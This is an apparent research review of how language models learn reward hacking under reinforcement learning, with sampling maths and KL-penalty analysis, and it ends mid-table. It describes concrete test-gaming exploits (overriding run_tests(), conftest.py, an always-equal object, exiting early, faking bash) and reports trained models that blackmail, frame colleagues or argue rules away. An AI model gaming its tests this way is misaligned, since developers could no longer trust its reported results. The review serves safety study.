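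In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to remove the association. They wrote about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable and useful because it helps developers find holes in their tests. One document retells the story of the CoastRunners boat. Jose and Stastny trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents, then applied reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompt hinted at the available hacks, which included hard-coding the expected answers and exiting the program before any test could run.

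The documents had worked by every direct measure. The model spoke well of reward hacking, maintained this view under hostile questioning, and approved of its own hacks. But after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. The four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined ten measures, including attempts at blackmail and at framing a colleague. The five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

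A short instruction weakened the link between hacking and other misconduct, which 200 million tokens of documents had failed to do. When the prompt during reinforcement learning included a statement that hacking was acceptable in this case, the models still learned to hack but stayed about as well behaved as models that had not. When documents instead linked hacking to a new and unrelated trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to hack also acquired that trait. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They presume that the old link between hacking and misconduct comes from pretraining, but Llama had already gone through instruction tuning, which may also have contributed.

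The experiment also gives weak evidence that the norm slowed the hacking. Models trained on the approving documents learned to hack sooner and more reliably than the others. The documents both described and praised hacks, but the prompts gave both groups hints, so the praise probably explains part of the difference. Where the other models did learn to hack, both groups ended with hack rates close to 100 percent.

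### A rule against gaming, and a reward for it

If the disapproval in ordinary text is too weak to withstand a reward, developers might strengthen it. Khursheed and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b, using a written constitution of five rules. The rule "Never Game an Evaluation" forbids exploiting loopholes in tests and requires the model to say plainly when it can't complete a task. In what they call character training, they trained the model on documents about the constitution, then on sample answers consistent with it, and finally with reinforcement learning in which another model judged how well the answers followed it. To test whether the reasons behind a rule matter, they used different versions of the constitution, including one that simply assigned the rules to the model and one that justified them by loyalty to America.

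Before receiving any reward for hacking, the character-trained models hacked less than the original gpt-oss-20b on single requests such as the battery guide, but about as often in a test on repairs to real software projects. So the rule hadn't carried over from conversation to software repair.

Khursheed and colleagues then ran 50 steps of reinforcement learning in coding environments that could all be hacked. In some, the model could edit the test cases that determined its reward. They measured the effect with ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task, so a model can pass only by hacking. They prompted the model to stop and report any faulty test.

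On the benchmark's short programming problems, the original model's hack rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The model with assigned rules reached 52 percent, and the one with rules grounded in loyalty to America reached 13 percent. Repeated runs of the same training differed so much that the researchers don't regard this gap as a real difference. With all runs pooled, the character-trained models' hack rate was about 29 percent, so character training may have reduced hacking somewhat but clearly didn't prevent it. Adding questions about the constitution to the training, with a reward for following it, didn't help on these problems either.

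More of the character survived outside coding. After all the models had learned to hack on code, the character-trained ones still hacked about half as often as the original on the single requests. A control experiment also points to the reward as the cause. Training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, with the tests restored before grading, reduced hacking on the software repairs to below its earlier level. On the short problems, hacking stayed at 0.5 percent with assigned rules and rose to 6.4 percent with the other constitution.

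The study is limited because it covers one fairly small model, with one round of character training for each constitution, and because real training tasks are not all hackable. It also does not show that the original reluctance was unreal, since a rate of 3 percent under instructions not to cheat is low. But a rule that developers deliberately train into a model should be at least as strong as the scattered disapproval in web text, and this one failed within 50 steps.

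A separate experiment in the study shows how a model can break a rule it still holds. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers 60 percent of the time and the original model 82 percent, but by 120 steps the difference had almost disappeared. In 92 percent of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34 percent of the original model's.

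Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they trained models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits, and report that the gains spread to other areas and persisted under adversarial pressure. Both results can be right, since a trained disposition may withstand some kinds of pressure but still change when a reward consistently favours the opposite.

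Very little contrary training may be enough to override what a model has learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a dispatcher assigns ships to trade routes by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about charter-following dispatchers, and then on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the sample decisions with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent.

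Profit-seeking was somewhat harder to reduce. In a model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, the same number of contrary examples reduced it from 92 to 46 percent. Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's effect even without contrary examples. In another model, the charter documents' advantage over unrelated documents was 34 percentage points after supervised training on the ambiguous decisions, but only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

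One model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the other 13 percent of the time, but the two were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both could recite its clauses, and they endorsed it about equally often.

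## How training finds a rare exploit

In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, the model stopped following a trained-in rule against gaming tests within 50 steps, but it had already hacked occasionally before the training began. If human data makes an exploit rare enough, a model will never try it, and its disposition to cheat won't matter.

### What a training run samples

An exploit has to turn up in at least one rollout before training can reinforce it. Suppose the model uses an exploit with probability p in each attempt, and a run contains N independent rollouts. The chance that every attempt misses the exploit is (1 − p)^N, so

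probability of at least one occurrence = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A run with 500 steps, 64 problems per step and 32 attempts per problem has 1,024,000 rollouts. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used runs of about this size at Meta, if their batch of 64 counts problems. If it counts single attempts, their runs had 32,000 rollouts.

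| Chance of the exploit per attempt | Found in 32,000 rollouts | Found in 1,024,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 3% | 64% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10⁶⁰ | never | never |

The last row is a specific string of 20 tokens, and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing each token. If that string is the only one that fools the grader, no training run will find it by sampling.

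Most exploits in code can be written in many ways. A program that quits before the tests run, for example, can vary in its wording, comments and variable names. p is the sum of the probabilities of all these versions, which makes it hard to estimate. In a follow-up to its work on hackable coding problems, EleutherAI tested GPT-OSS-20B after a single step of fine-tuning on sample exploits. It started the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and scaled the result down by how improbable those opening words were. This gave an estimated hack rate of 3 in a billion. Plain sampling produced only two exploits, but that was a rate of about 3 in 10,000.

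Under the first figure, 1,024,000 rollouts would have a 0.3 percent chance of producing at least one exploit. Under the second, they would produce about 300. The estimate was so low because the chosen openings missed most of the wordings that led the model to an exploit.

Plain sampling can also find no hacking in a model that will hack hundreds of times during training. For four of the exploit types, EleutherAI found no cases at the first three checkpoints it tested, in about 4,000 attempts each time. If the true rate were 0.075 percent, 4,000 attempts would still produce no cases about 5 percent of the time, but a run of 1,024,000 rollouts would contain about 770 exploits.

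The early exploits also looked accidental. EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared for 62.5 percent of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, compared with 17 percent of 192 at a later one. Sam Marks and his commenter had disagreed about whether agents explore by small slips or by deliberate guesses, and here the slips came first. If that is typical, disapproval of cheating may do little to prevent the first discovery, because the model finds the exploit without trying to cheat. But EleutherAI trained the model on examples of exploits rather than on rewards, and its problem descriptions contained hints.

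The formula assumes that p is constant, but p will change during the run. An exploit might need two unusual steps, each with a chance of one in a thousand, so that both occur together once in a million attempts. If the model learns to take the first step routinely for a legitimate purpose, such as editing test files to add missing cases, the exploit's chance rises to one in a thousand. Training can also make exploits rarer if the model settles early on legitimate methods that work.

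Pretraining can also make a behaviour likely enough for training to find, as Byrnes's figures for a difficult proof suggested. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a given ten-token line of code once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, whereas a language model often writes "return True".

### How one success becomes a habit

Most of the experiments on this question use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Like the simpler rule described earlier, it subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem, but it also divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives each attempt its advantage:

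advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in eight passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The passing attempt gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failing attempt gets about −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a success count more the rarer it is. With two passes in eight, each gets only +1.73, while a single pass in 32 gets +5.57.

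Whether this favours an exploit depends on how the honest attempts do. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, all eight attempts in a group without an exploit fail, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. When an exploit first appears, it is the only success for the algorithm to reinforce. If four honest attempts pass alongside the exploit and three fail, all five passing attempts get an advantage of +0.77, so the algorithm reinforces each honest solution as much as the exploit. If all eight pass, one of them by cheating, every advantage is again zero and there is no update.

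In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that their models, especially the more capable ones, learned to hack more consistently when trained on harder programming problems. They had filtered these problems until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent.

Under GRPO, a rare exploit takes longest to produce its first few successes. Suppose, as a simplification, that each occurrence doubles the exploit's probability. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout takes a million rollouts on average to appear, then half a million to appear again, then a quarter of a million, so it becomes common after about two million rollouts, half of which pass before it first appears. In a real run, one success may have a much smaller effect, and thousands of updates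 on other problems may undo that effect before the next success.

### Models that had to find the exploit themselves

The best evidence that training can fail to find an exploit comes from EleutherAI's failed attempts to produce hacking by reinforcement learning. The group mainly used Alibaba's Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights. It tried both single answers and answers revised after feedback, and varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. Every problem description contained a disguised hint from which the model could in principle work out the exploit. Hacking grew faster only when the prompt explicitly told the model to look for hacks.

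To find out why, EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the new exploits when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5 percent. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's behavior changes slowly and that hacking learned on one problem carries over poorly to others, which would also explain the slow reinforcement learning.

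That makes the result less reassuring about rarity than it first appears. The model can find a third of the exploits on request but mostly doesn't use them, and a different model with the same ability did.

Nor are Qwen 3 models always slow to hack. Another team trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews. The prompt stated that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. It didn't mention that an answer could include its own function of that name, which would replace the real one:

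```python
class Solution:
    def find_median(self, a, b):
        return 0            # wrong

def run_tests():            # replaces the grader's version
    pass
```

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of attempts. The team neither described the loophole nor asked for hacking, yet hacking overtook honest success in every such run within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, the models hacked in 79 percent of attempts, and in another 14 percent they gave a correct answer but still wrote a replacement test function. The hacking rate stayed at about zero in models trained without the loophole. The team also ran four variations of the prompt or the loophole once each, and all four led to hacking within 200 steps.

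The sampling formula makes this unsurprising. Each step used 256 attempts, so at a rate of 0.09 percent the model would try the exploit about once every four or five steps, or about 18 times in the first 80. A rate that would be very low in an evaluation was therefore not low for a training run. The first attempts may well have been innocent, since programmers often end an answer with a small test function and the prompt supplied the name for one.

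The experiment also shows how hard it is to reverse the process on difficult problems. In one test, the team penalized hacks with a simulated detector that was right 90 percent of the time. A caught hack earned 0.5 points for its format alone, and one that slipped through earned 3.5, so hacks earned an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure earned 0.5. Hacking therefore still paid better than trying and failing, and in one run it spread despite the penalty.

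The two experiments differ in how many exploits they rewarded, which probably matters more than the size of the model. Every LeetCode problem had the same loophole, with the same function name, so each success made the same few tokens more likely on every problem. EleutherAI's problems divided the reward among 26 exploits with separate graders, so a success with one did little to make the other 25 more likely, at least in a model that doesn't generalise from one hack to the next.

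*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on a single task. Each model gets a few numbers and has to combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. It edits two files, one with the problem and one with the test, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the test always return True. The reward depends only on whether the test passes, and a separate check shows whether the arithmetic is right.

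Two of the eight models learned to cheat under reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although they could see and edit the test throughout. These results support the claim that exploits are hard to find, but only for these models and runs of this length.

A small number of cheating examples was enough to change this. Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on solutions from a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common practice, kept every one that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, were cheats, because o4-mini had occasionally tampered with the test when it couldn't solve a problem. After fine-tuning on this set, the six models still almost never cheated. Cheating then rose sharply within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It peaked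 at 80 to 90 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but stayed below 20 percent in two smaller models and near zero in Llama 3.1 8B.

A control run supports the idea that the few cheats in the fine-tuning set caused the cheating. Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, the most susceptible model. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. In further tests on sets of 2,000 examples, cheating began sooner when a larger share of the examples were cheats.

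The examples also determined which exploit the model adopted. Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by overriding the test, as in the examples. Qwen2.5-3B, which had found its exploit without examples, never altered the test and instead changed the target to a number it could reach. We would expect this if training reinforces whichever exploit the model samples first.

Once a model learns one exploit, it can become more likely to use others. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary coding problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, and let them see some of the tests. Of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed those tests, 3 percent cheated before any of this training and 38 percent cheated after it, mostly by hard-coding answers.

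Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov had the most success getting models to find hacks without examples or descriptions of them. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a varied collection of hackable coding tasks. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily, though Yudelson and Ivanov helped by arranging the tasks in a curriculum that encouraged exploration and by changing the mix as the models mastered some of the tasks.

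The researchers designed one group of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them. The tests differed from task to task, but each was a command that reported success by returning the code 0. GPT-OSS learned to replace bash, the program that ran the commands, with a dummy that always returned 0. The researchers had not planned for this, and it's hard to imagine the model doing it in an ordinary conversation. It may have reached this exploit through a series of easier hacks.

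However, Kimi never found the hacks in a set of software repair tasks. In unfamiliar environments, both models tended to stop after trying the first exploit they came up with, even where looking around the file system would have revealed the reward function.

None of these experiments starts with a model trained only on human data. The developers of Qwen 3, GPT-OSS and Kimi had trained them in other ways before release. During Yudelson and Ivanov's training, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, a phrase few programmers would write. Some of these models' readiness to hack may come from earlier reinforcement learning.

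### Experiments that supply the exploit

Other well-known experiments skip the search. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emergent misalignment in models that learn to hack on coding tasks. As Golechha and colleagues describe the design, the researchers told the model about three hacks in advance, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents that they added to its pretraining. They then applied reinforcement learning in Anthropic's own coding environments. One hack ends the program with a success code before any test can fail. Another adds a settings file called conftest.py, which makes pytest, a common testing tool for Python, report failed tests as passed. The third returns an object that claims to equal anything:

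```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

It made sense for the researchers to supply the hacks, because they wanted to know what happens after a model learns to hack and needed models that reliably did. They may also have had a more practical reason. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly had a very hard time getting Claude to find hacks without a prompt or documents. This account is second-hand, but it fits EleutherAI's experience.

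Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and about 70,000 synthetic documents. The documents taught the models about the hacks but mostly didn't make them hack more before reinforcement learning began, as defenders of the argument from human data would expect. Reinforcement learning then taught two Olmo 3 models to use the hacks, but not GPT-OSS 20B or 120B. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them under most settings, even though the prompt also asked them not to.

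The researchers had to encourage exploration even though the models had read about the hacks thousands of times in the documents, so sampling was evidently still a bottleneck. They sampled more attempts per problem, which makes a rare behaviour more likely to appear in a group. They also raised the cap on how much a single update can increase a token's probability, which lets training reinforce the behaviour more strongly when it does appear.

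GPT-OSS 120B failed to learn hacking from documents in this experiment, but it found hacks without any documents in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment. Their tasks were more varied and were arranged in a curriculum, so the environment seems to matter as much as the model. A low hack rate on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence about the rate on another.

The Meta study by Hu and colleagues comes closest to measuring what the supplied knowledge contributes. Its main subject is how hacking spreads between cooperating agents, but it begins with four single models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and 1,461 hard competition problems. The reward came from a grader open to the same three hacks. A strict grader, which ran the code separately and compared the answers, served only to check the results.

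In one setting where the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to pass the leaky grader while almost never passing the strict one, so nearly every success was a hack. Prompts that forbade hacking delayed it and modestly reduced it. When Hu and colleagues questioned one model trained under such a prompt, it still recognized the tricks as hacks but often described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

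In the other setting, the models read about 49,000 documents before reinforcement learning, and the prompt didn't mention hacking. All four again learned to hack, though one did so later and less often. The documents taught the models about the hacks but condemned the hacks throughout. Every fact about a hack that Hu and colleagues wanted the documents to convey described it as misaligned behaviour, yet the models still learned to hack under reinforcement learning. The two Qwen models also learned to hard-code test answers, which was not among the three hacks.

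Hu and colleagues also trained two of the models by reinforcement learning without the documents. These models rarely passed even the leaky grader. They were too weak to solve such hard problems and didn't find the hacks, so there was almost nothing to reinforce. Models given the documents but no reinforcement learning also rarely passed, so the hacking required both.

These results support the claim that some exploits are hard to find, since the same reward had little effect on models that lacked the documents. But these exploits are hard to find only while models don't know about them, and the hacks are simple and publicly documented. The pytest manuals explain what conftest.py can do, and the research papers describe all three hacks in detail. Models pretrained on newer text will probably know them without any synthetic documents.

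### Sharpening or new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. If it only improves reliability, a model can't learn an exploit that its base policy would never produce.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for finding an exploit. Sharpening should raise pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, whereas new abilities should raise both.

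*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) is the best-known case for sharpening. It compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given many. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning. Countdown-Code fits that contrast well, since it was o4-mini's solutions that enabled most models to find the exploit.

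*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a later test with Qwen3-14B that supports the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. The training had concentrated probability on answers the model was already likely to give, leaving less for rarer answers that solved other problems.

ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, took the opposite view. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, gives the general argument that models can discover really new solutions if they have unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. In *KARL* (2026), an agent built on the model GLM 4.5 Air did better with two attempts after training than the untrained model did with sixteen. Judging by its title, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity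 in LLMs* (2026) attributes gains in reasoning to curricula, which Yudelson and Ivanov also used to help their models find hacks.

The review suggests that both sides may be right about different tasks: reinforcement learning improves reliability on tasks the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its ability. It also cites a proof that such training can't make progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. But a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, however small, so in practice the question is how rare a correct answer can be before training misses it.

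The usual tests often miss solutions that a model finds only rarely. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 6 percent chance of solving it in 64, so pass@64 will usually count the problem as one the model can't solve. But a training run with a million attempts at such problems would include about a thousand successes. A test with sixteen attempts can miss even more frequent solutions, because a model with a 5 percent chance of success fails all sixteen times 44 percent of the time.

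Sharpening alone can make a rare exploit common. Qwen3-4B went from trying the run_tests() hack in 0.09 percent of attempts to hacking in 79 percent, which required no new ability. If Yue and colleagues are right, their result is reassuring only about exploits that are practically absent from the base policy.

Even that protection is incomplete if reinforcement learning can strengthen simple steps that a model already performs and combine them into long solutions that the base model lacked, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. An exploit can have the same structure. Suppose it takes four steps, such as finding the test file, reading it, changing a setting and rerunning the tests, and the model has a 10 percent chance of taking each one. It then takes all four once in 10,000 attempts. If honest training on software repair raises each chance to 50 percent, the model takes all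 four in about 6 percent of attempts, before the exploit has earned any reward.

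## What holds the trained model near its starting point

An exploit that training has found can still stay rare if something keeps the model close to its base policy. A low learning rate and a cap on each update slow the model's drift, but over enough steps it can drift far. Developers limit the total drift with a KL penalty, which discourages good and bad departures from the base policy alike.

### What an exploit costs

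With the penalty, training tries to maximize

average reward − β × D(π‖π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to a complete output y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the base policy gives to it. The average is over outputs drawn from π, and the weight β sets how heavily divergence counts. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(π‖π₀) = sum over all outputs y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

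It is zero when the two policies agree on everything. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If r(y) is the reward for output y, the best possible policy π* is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means we divide the right-hand side by its total over all outputs, Z, so the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into β log Z − β D(π‖π*). Only D(π‖π*) depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*, so that is where the objective is largest. Marks's agent that weights each course of play by e^reward is the case β = 1.

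Suppose the base policy uses an exploit once in a million attempts, the exploit earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

| β | Factor e^(1/β) | Exploit's share under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2% |
| 0.072 | about 1 million | about 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving the weight on the KL penalty, β, from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the exploit from rare to nearly universal. If the starting model uses the exploit once in a million answers, a model that always uses it has diverged from the starting model by log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. The penalty for that divergence is 1.38 points of reward at β = 0.1, which is more than the exploit adds, and 0.69 points at β = 0.05, which is less. Over a 500-token answer, 13.8 nats averages less than 0.03 nats per token, so a developer who watches the per-token average may see very little change.

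The same table applies to a correct proof that the base policy writes once in a million attempts, so a penalty strong enough to keep the exploit at 2 percent also keeps the proof at 2 percent.

The formula supports the argument from human data more strongly on problems the model can also solve honestly. It multiplies the probabilities of honest solutions and exploits that earn the same reward by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays where pretraining and instruction tuning left it. Exploits take over only on problems where the model has no honest solutions. For example, if the base policy solves a problem honestly in 10 percent of attempts and cheats in one attempt in a million, then about one success in 100,000 will be a cheat, whatever the value of β.

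Real training doesn't adjust each output separately, though, because all outputs depend on the same weights. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when the share of hacks among accepted answers grows under an unpenalized reward. One cause is leakage: the change in weights that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make hacks more likely than correct answers. The other is that hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so a growing share can speed up its own growth. Leakage can also be negative, in which case reinforcing correct answers counteracts the growth in hacks.

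Moya and colleagues also proved a limit on any remedy that uses only the training record, meaning the prompts, the answers and the verifier's verdicts. Two possible worlds can have the same record even if the accepted answers that are correct in one are hacks in the other, and vice versa. A correction that removes hacks in one world would then remove correct answers in the other. This limit applies to regularization methods, including the KL penalty, but it rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible world. A KL penalty can still work well if the base policy already prefers correct answers to hacks, but defenders of human data need to show that it does.

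### Nonsense and extreme rewards

The penalty discourages outputs that no person would write. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a search algorithm to find token strings that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha rated highly. Llama 2-chat gave the best of these strings a probability of around e^−1340. If a model copied Llama 99 percent of the time and produced this string the other 1 percent, its divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats, and it would earn almost no extra reward. That is about the same divergence as always using an exploit to which Llama gives a one-in-a-million probability.

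This protection can fail if the reward occasionally takes enormous values. Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as the sum of an output's true quality and an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

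One can build such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of outputs with a reward above t to 10/t. Those outputs then add at least about 10 to the average reward. Suppose that under the base policy the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. With t = 100, that chance rises from one in a million to 10 percent, and the KL divergence from the base policy is about 1.1 nats. With t = 10,000, it rises from one in a trillion to 0.1 percent, and the divergence is only about 0.02 nats. The model then behaves almost exactly like the base policy, apart from very rare outputs with extremely high rewards. If errors in the reward produce those high values, average quality barely improves.

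This construction doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a reward above t is e^−t, it requires about 10 nats at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the quality of the best penalized policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

We can learn little about unit tests from either result. A reward that can only be 0 or 1 has no extreme values, and Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents the effect. But the reward in the one-in-a-million example is bounded too, and the exploit still dominates at β = 0.05. Kwa and colleagues found that the two learned reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, although they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. The theorem about heavy tails shows only that a bad policy exists near the base policy,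 not that training will reach it.

### Close to the model but not to the person

So far the base policy has stood in for human behaviour, but it is only a prediction of it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the difference matters. For example, a programmer might never delete a failing test, while a base policy that imitates her well deletes one in a thousand. The divergence from her to the base policy is only 0.001 nats. A trained model that always deletes the test is 6.9 nats from the base policy, but its divergence from the programmer is infinite because she has zero probability of deleting the test.

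Cohen and colleagues argue that, in new situations, more data does very little to help an imitator rule out what the person it imitates would never do. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the person acts and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that fits her record so far, there is a longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before and pursues maximum reward from then on. Both programs fit her record equally well, so the imitator gives the second one less weight only because it is longer.

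If the exception takes 20 extra bits to write, the altered program has about a millionth of the original's weight (1/2²⁰). The imitator must then give reward-seeking a probability of roughly one in a million once the event occurs, and a trained agent can switch to it by diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats. A realistic exception would be longer, since it has to specify how to find the actions with the highest reward. However, the bound on this divergence doesn't grow directly with the amount of data. More data only makes the simplest event that has not yet happened more complex, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows extraordinarily slowly.

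No computer can run this ideal imitator, and language models only roughly resemble it. The theorem also assumes that something both unprecedented and easy to describe will happen. The result is worrying only if policies with nearly maximal reward are harmful, and Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work for that claim.

The researchers tested part of the reasoning with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without instruction tuning. The model continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. A reinforcement-learning agent wrote the teacher's lines and was rewarded according to how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a small classifier. The researchers capped the agent's divergence from Mixtral's own predictions at 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token transcript, instead of applying a penalty.

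The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to fall silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used little, because Mixtral predicts more silence after a few empty lines. Agents with a 20-nat budget stayed silent much more reliably than those with 10 nats. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model's over those of the 10-nat agents 85 percent of the time.

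A divergence budget of 10 nats allows an agent to do in every conversation what the base model does in about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but moved more than 10 nats from the people the model had learned from. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same budget, so they recommend looking at the total divergence rather than the average per token.

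As a remedy, they propose a base policy that gives each action the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis about the person assigns to it. If these probabilities don't settle which action to take, the policy asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to build such a policy at the scale of a language model.

### Small changes over many steps

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions, each only slightly different from what the base policy would do. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied this problem in *Correlated Proxies*, using a simulated diabetes patient and a reward that put too much weight on the price of insulin. One agent gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, so its actions looked almost normal, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

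Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize a change in which states the agent visits and what it does there. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of (new frequency / old frequency − 1) over the situations the trained agent encounters. If ρ is the correlation between the measured and the true reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (measured gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

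The measured and true gains are both relative to the base policy, in units of its standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If an agent in a one-step task comes to always choose an exploit that the base policy chooses one time in a million, χ² is 999,999 but the KL divergence is 13.8. The bound is then useless, but a penalty based on χ² would have strongly discouraged the change, as it would a change to an equally rare honest solution.

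The guarantee holds only if the correlation is positive under the base policy and the trained agent never does anything that the base policy would never do. It is also not useful when the right-hand side is negative.

In the diabetes simulation, the base policy's true score was −72,600, and training without a penalty reduced it to −599,000. Training with the usual KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, no better than the base policy, while training with the χ² penalty on states and actions gave −47,600. An agent trained on the true reward scored −43,400. But Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

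For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing visited states. The two can differ for an agent that uses tools, but Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test one. If the agent worked on software, the visited states would include the project's files, so a tampered test file could stand out even if every command that led to it was ordinary. This would still require a base policy that rarely tampers with tests.

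### A penalty that stopped the hacking and most of the learning

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested a KL penalty on a coding exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the run_tests() loophole from the earlier experiment, using a prompt throughout that described the model as an expert Python programmer. They counted an answer as a hack only if the solution itself was wrong.

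| Training | Correct, training prompt | Hacks, training prompt | Hacks, prompt forbidding them |
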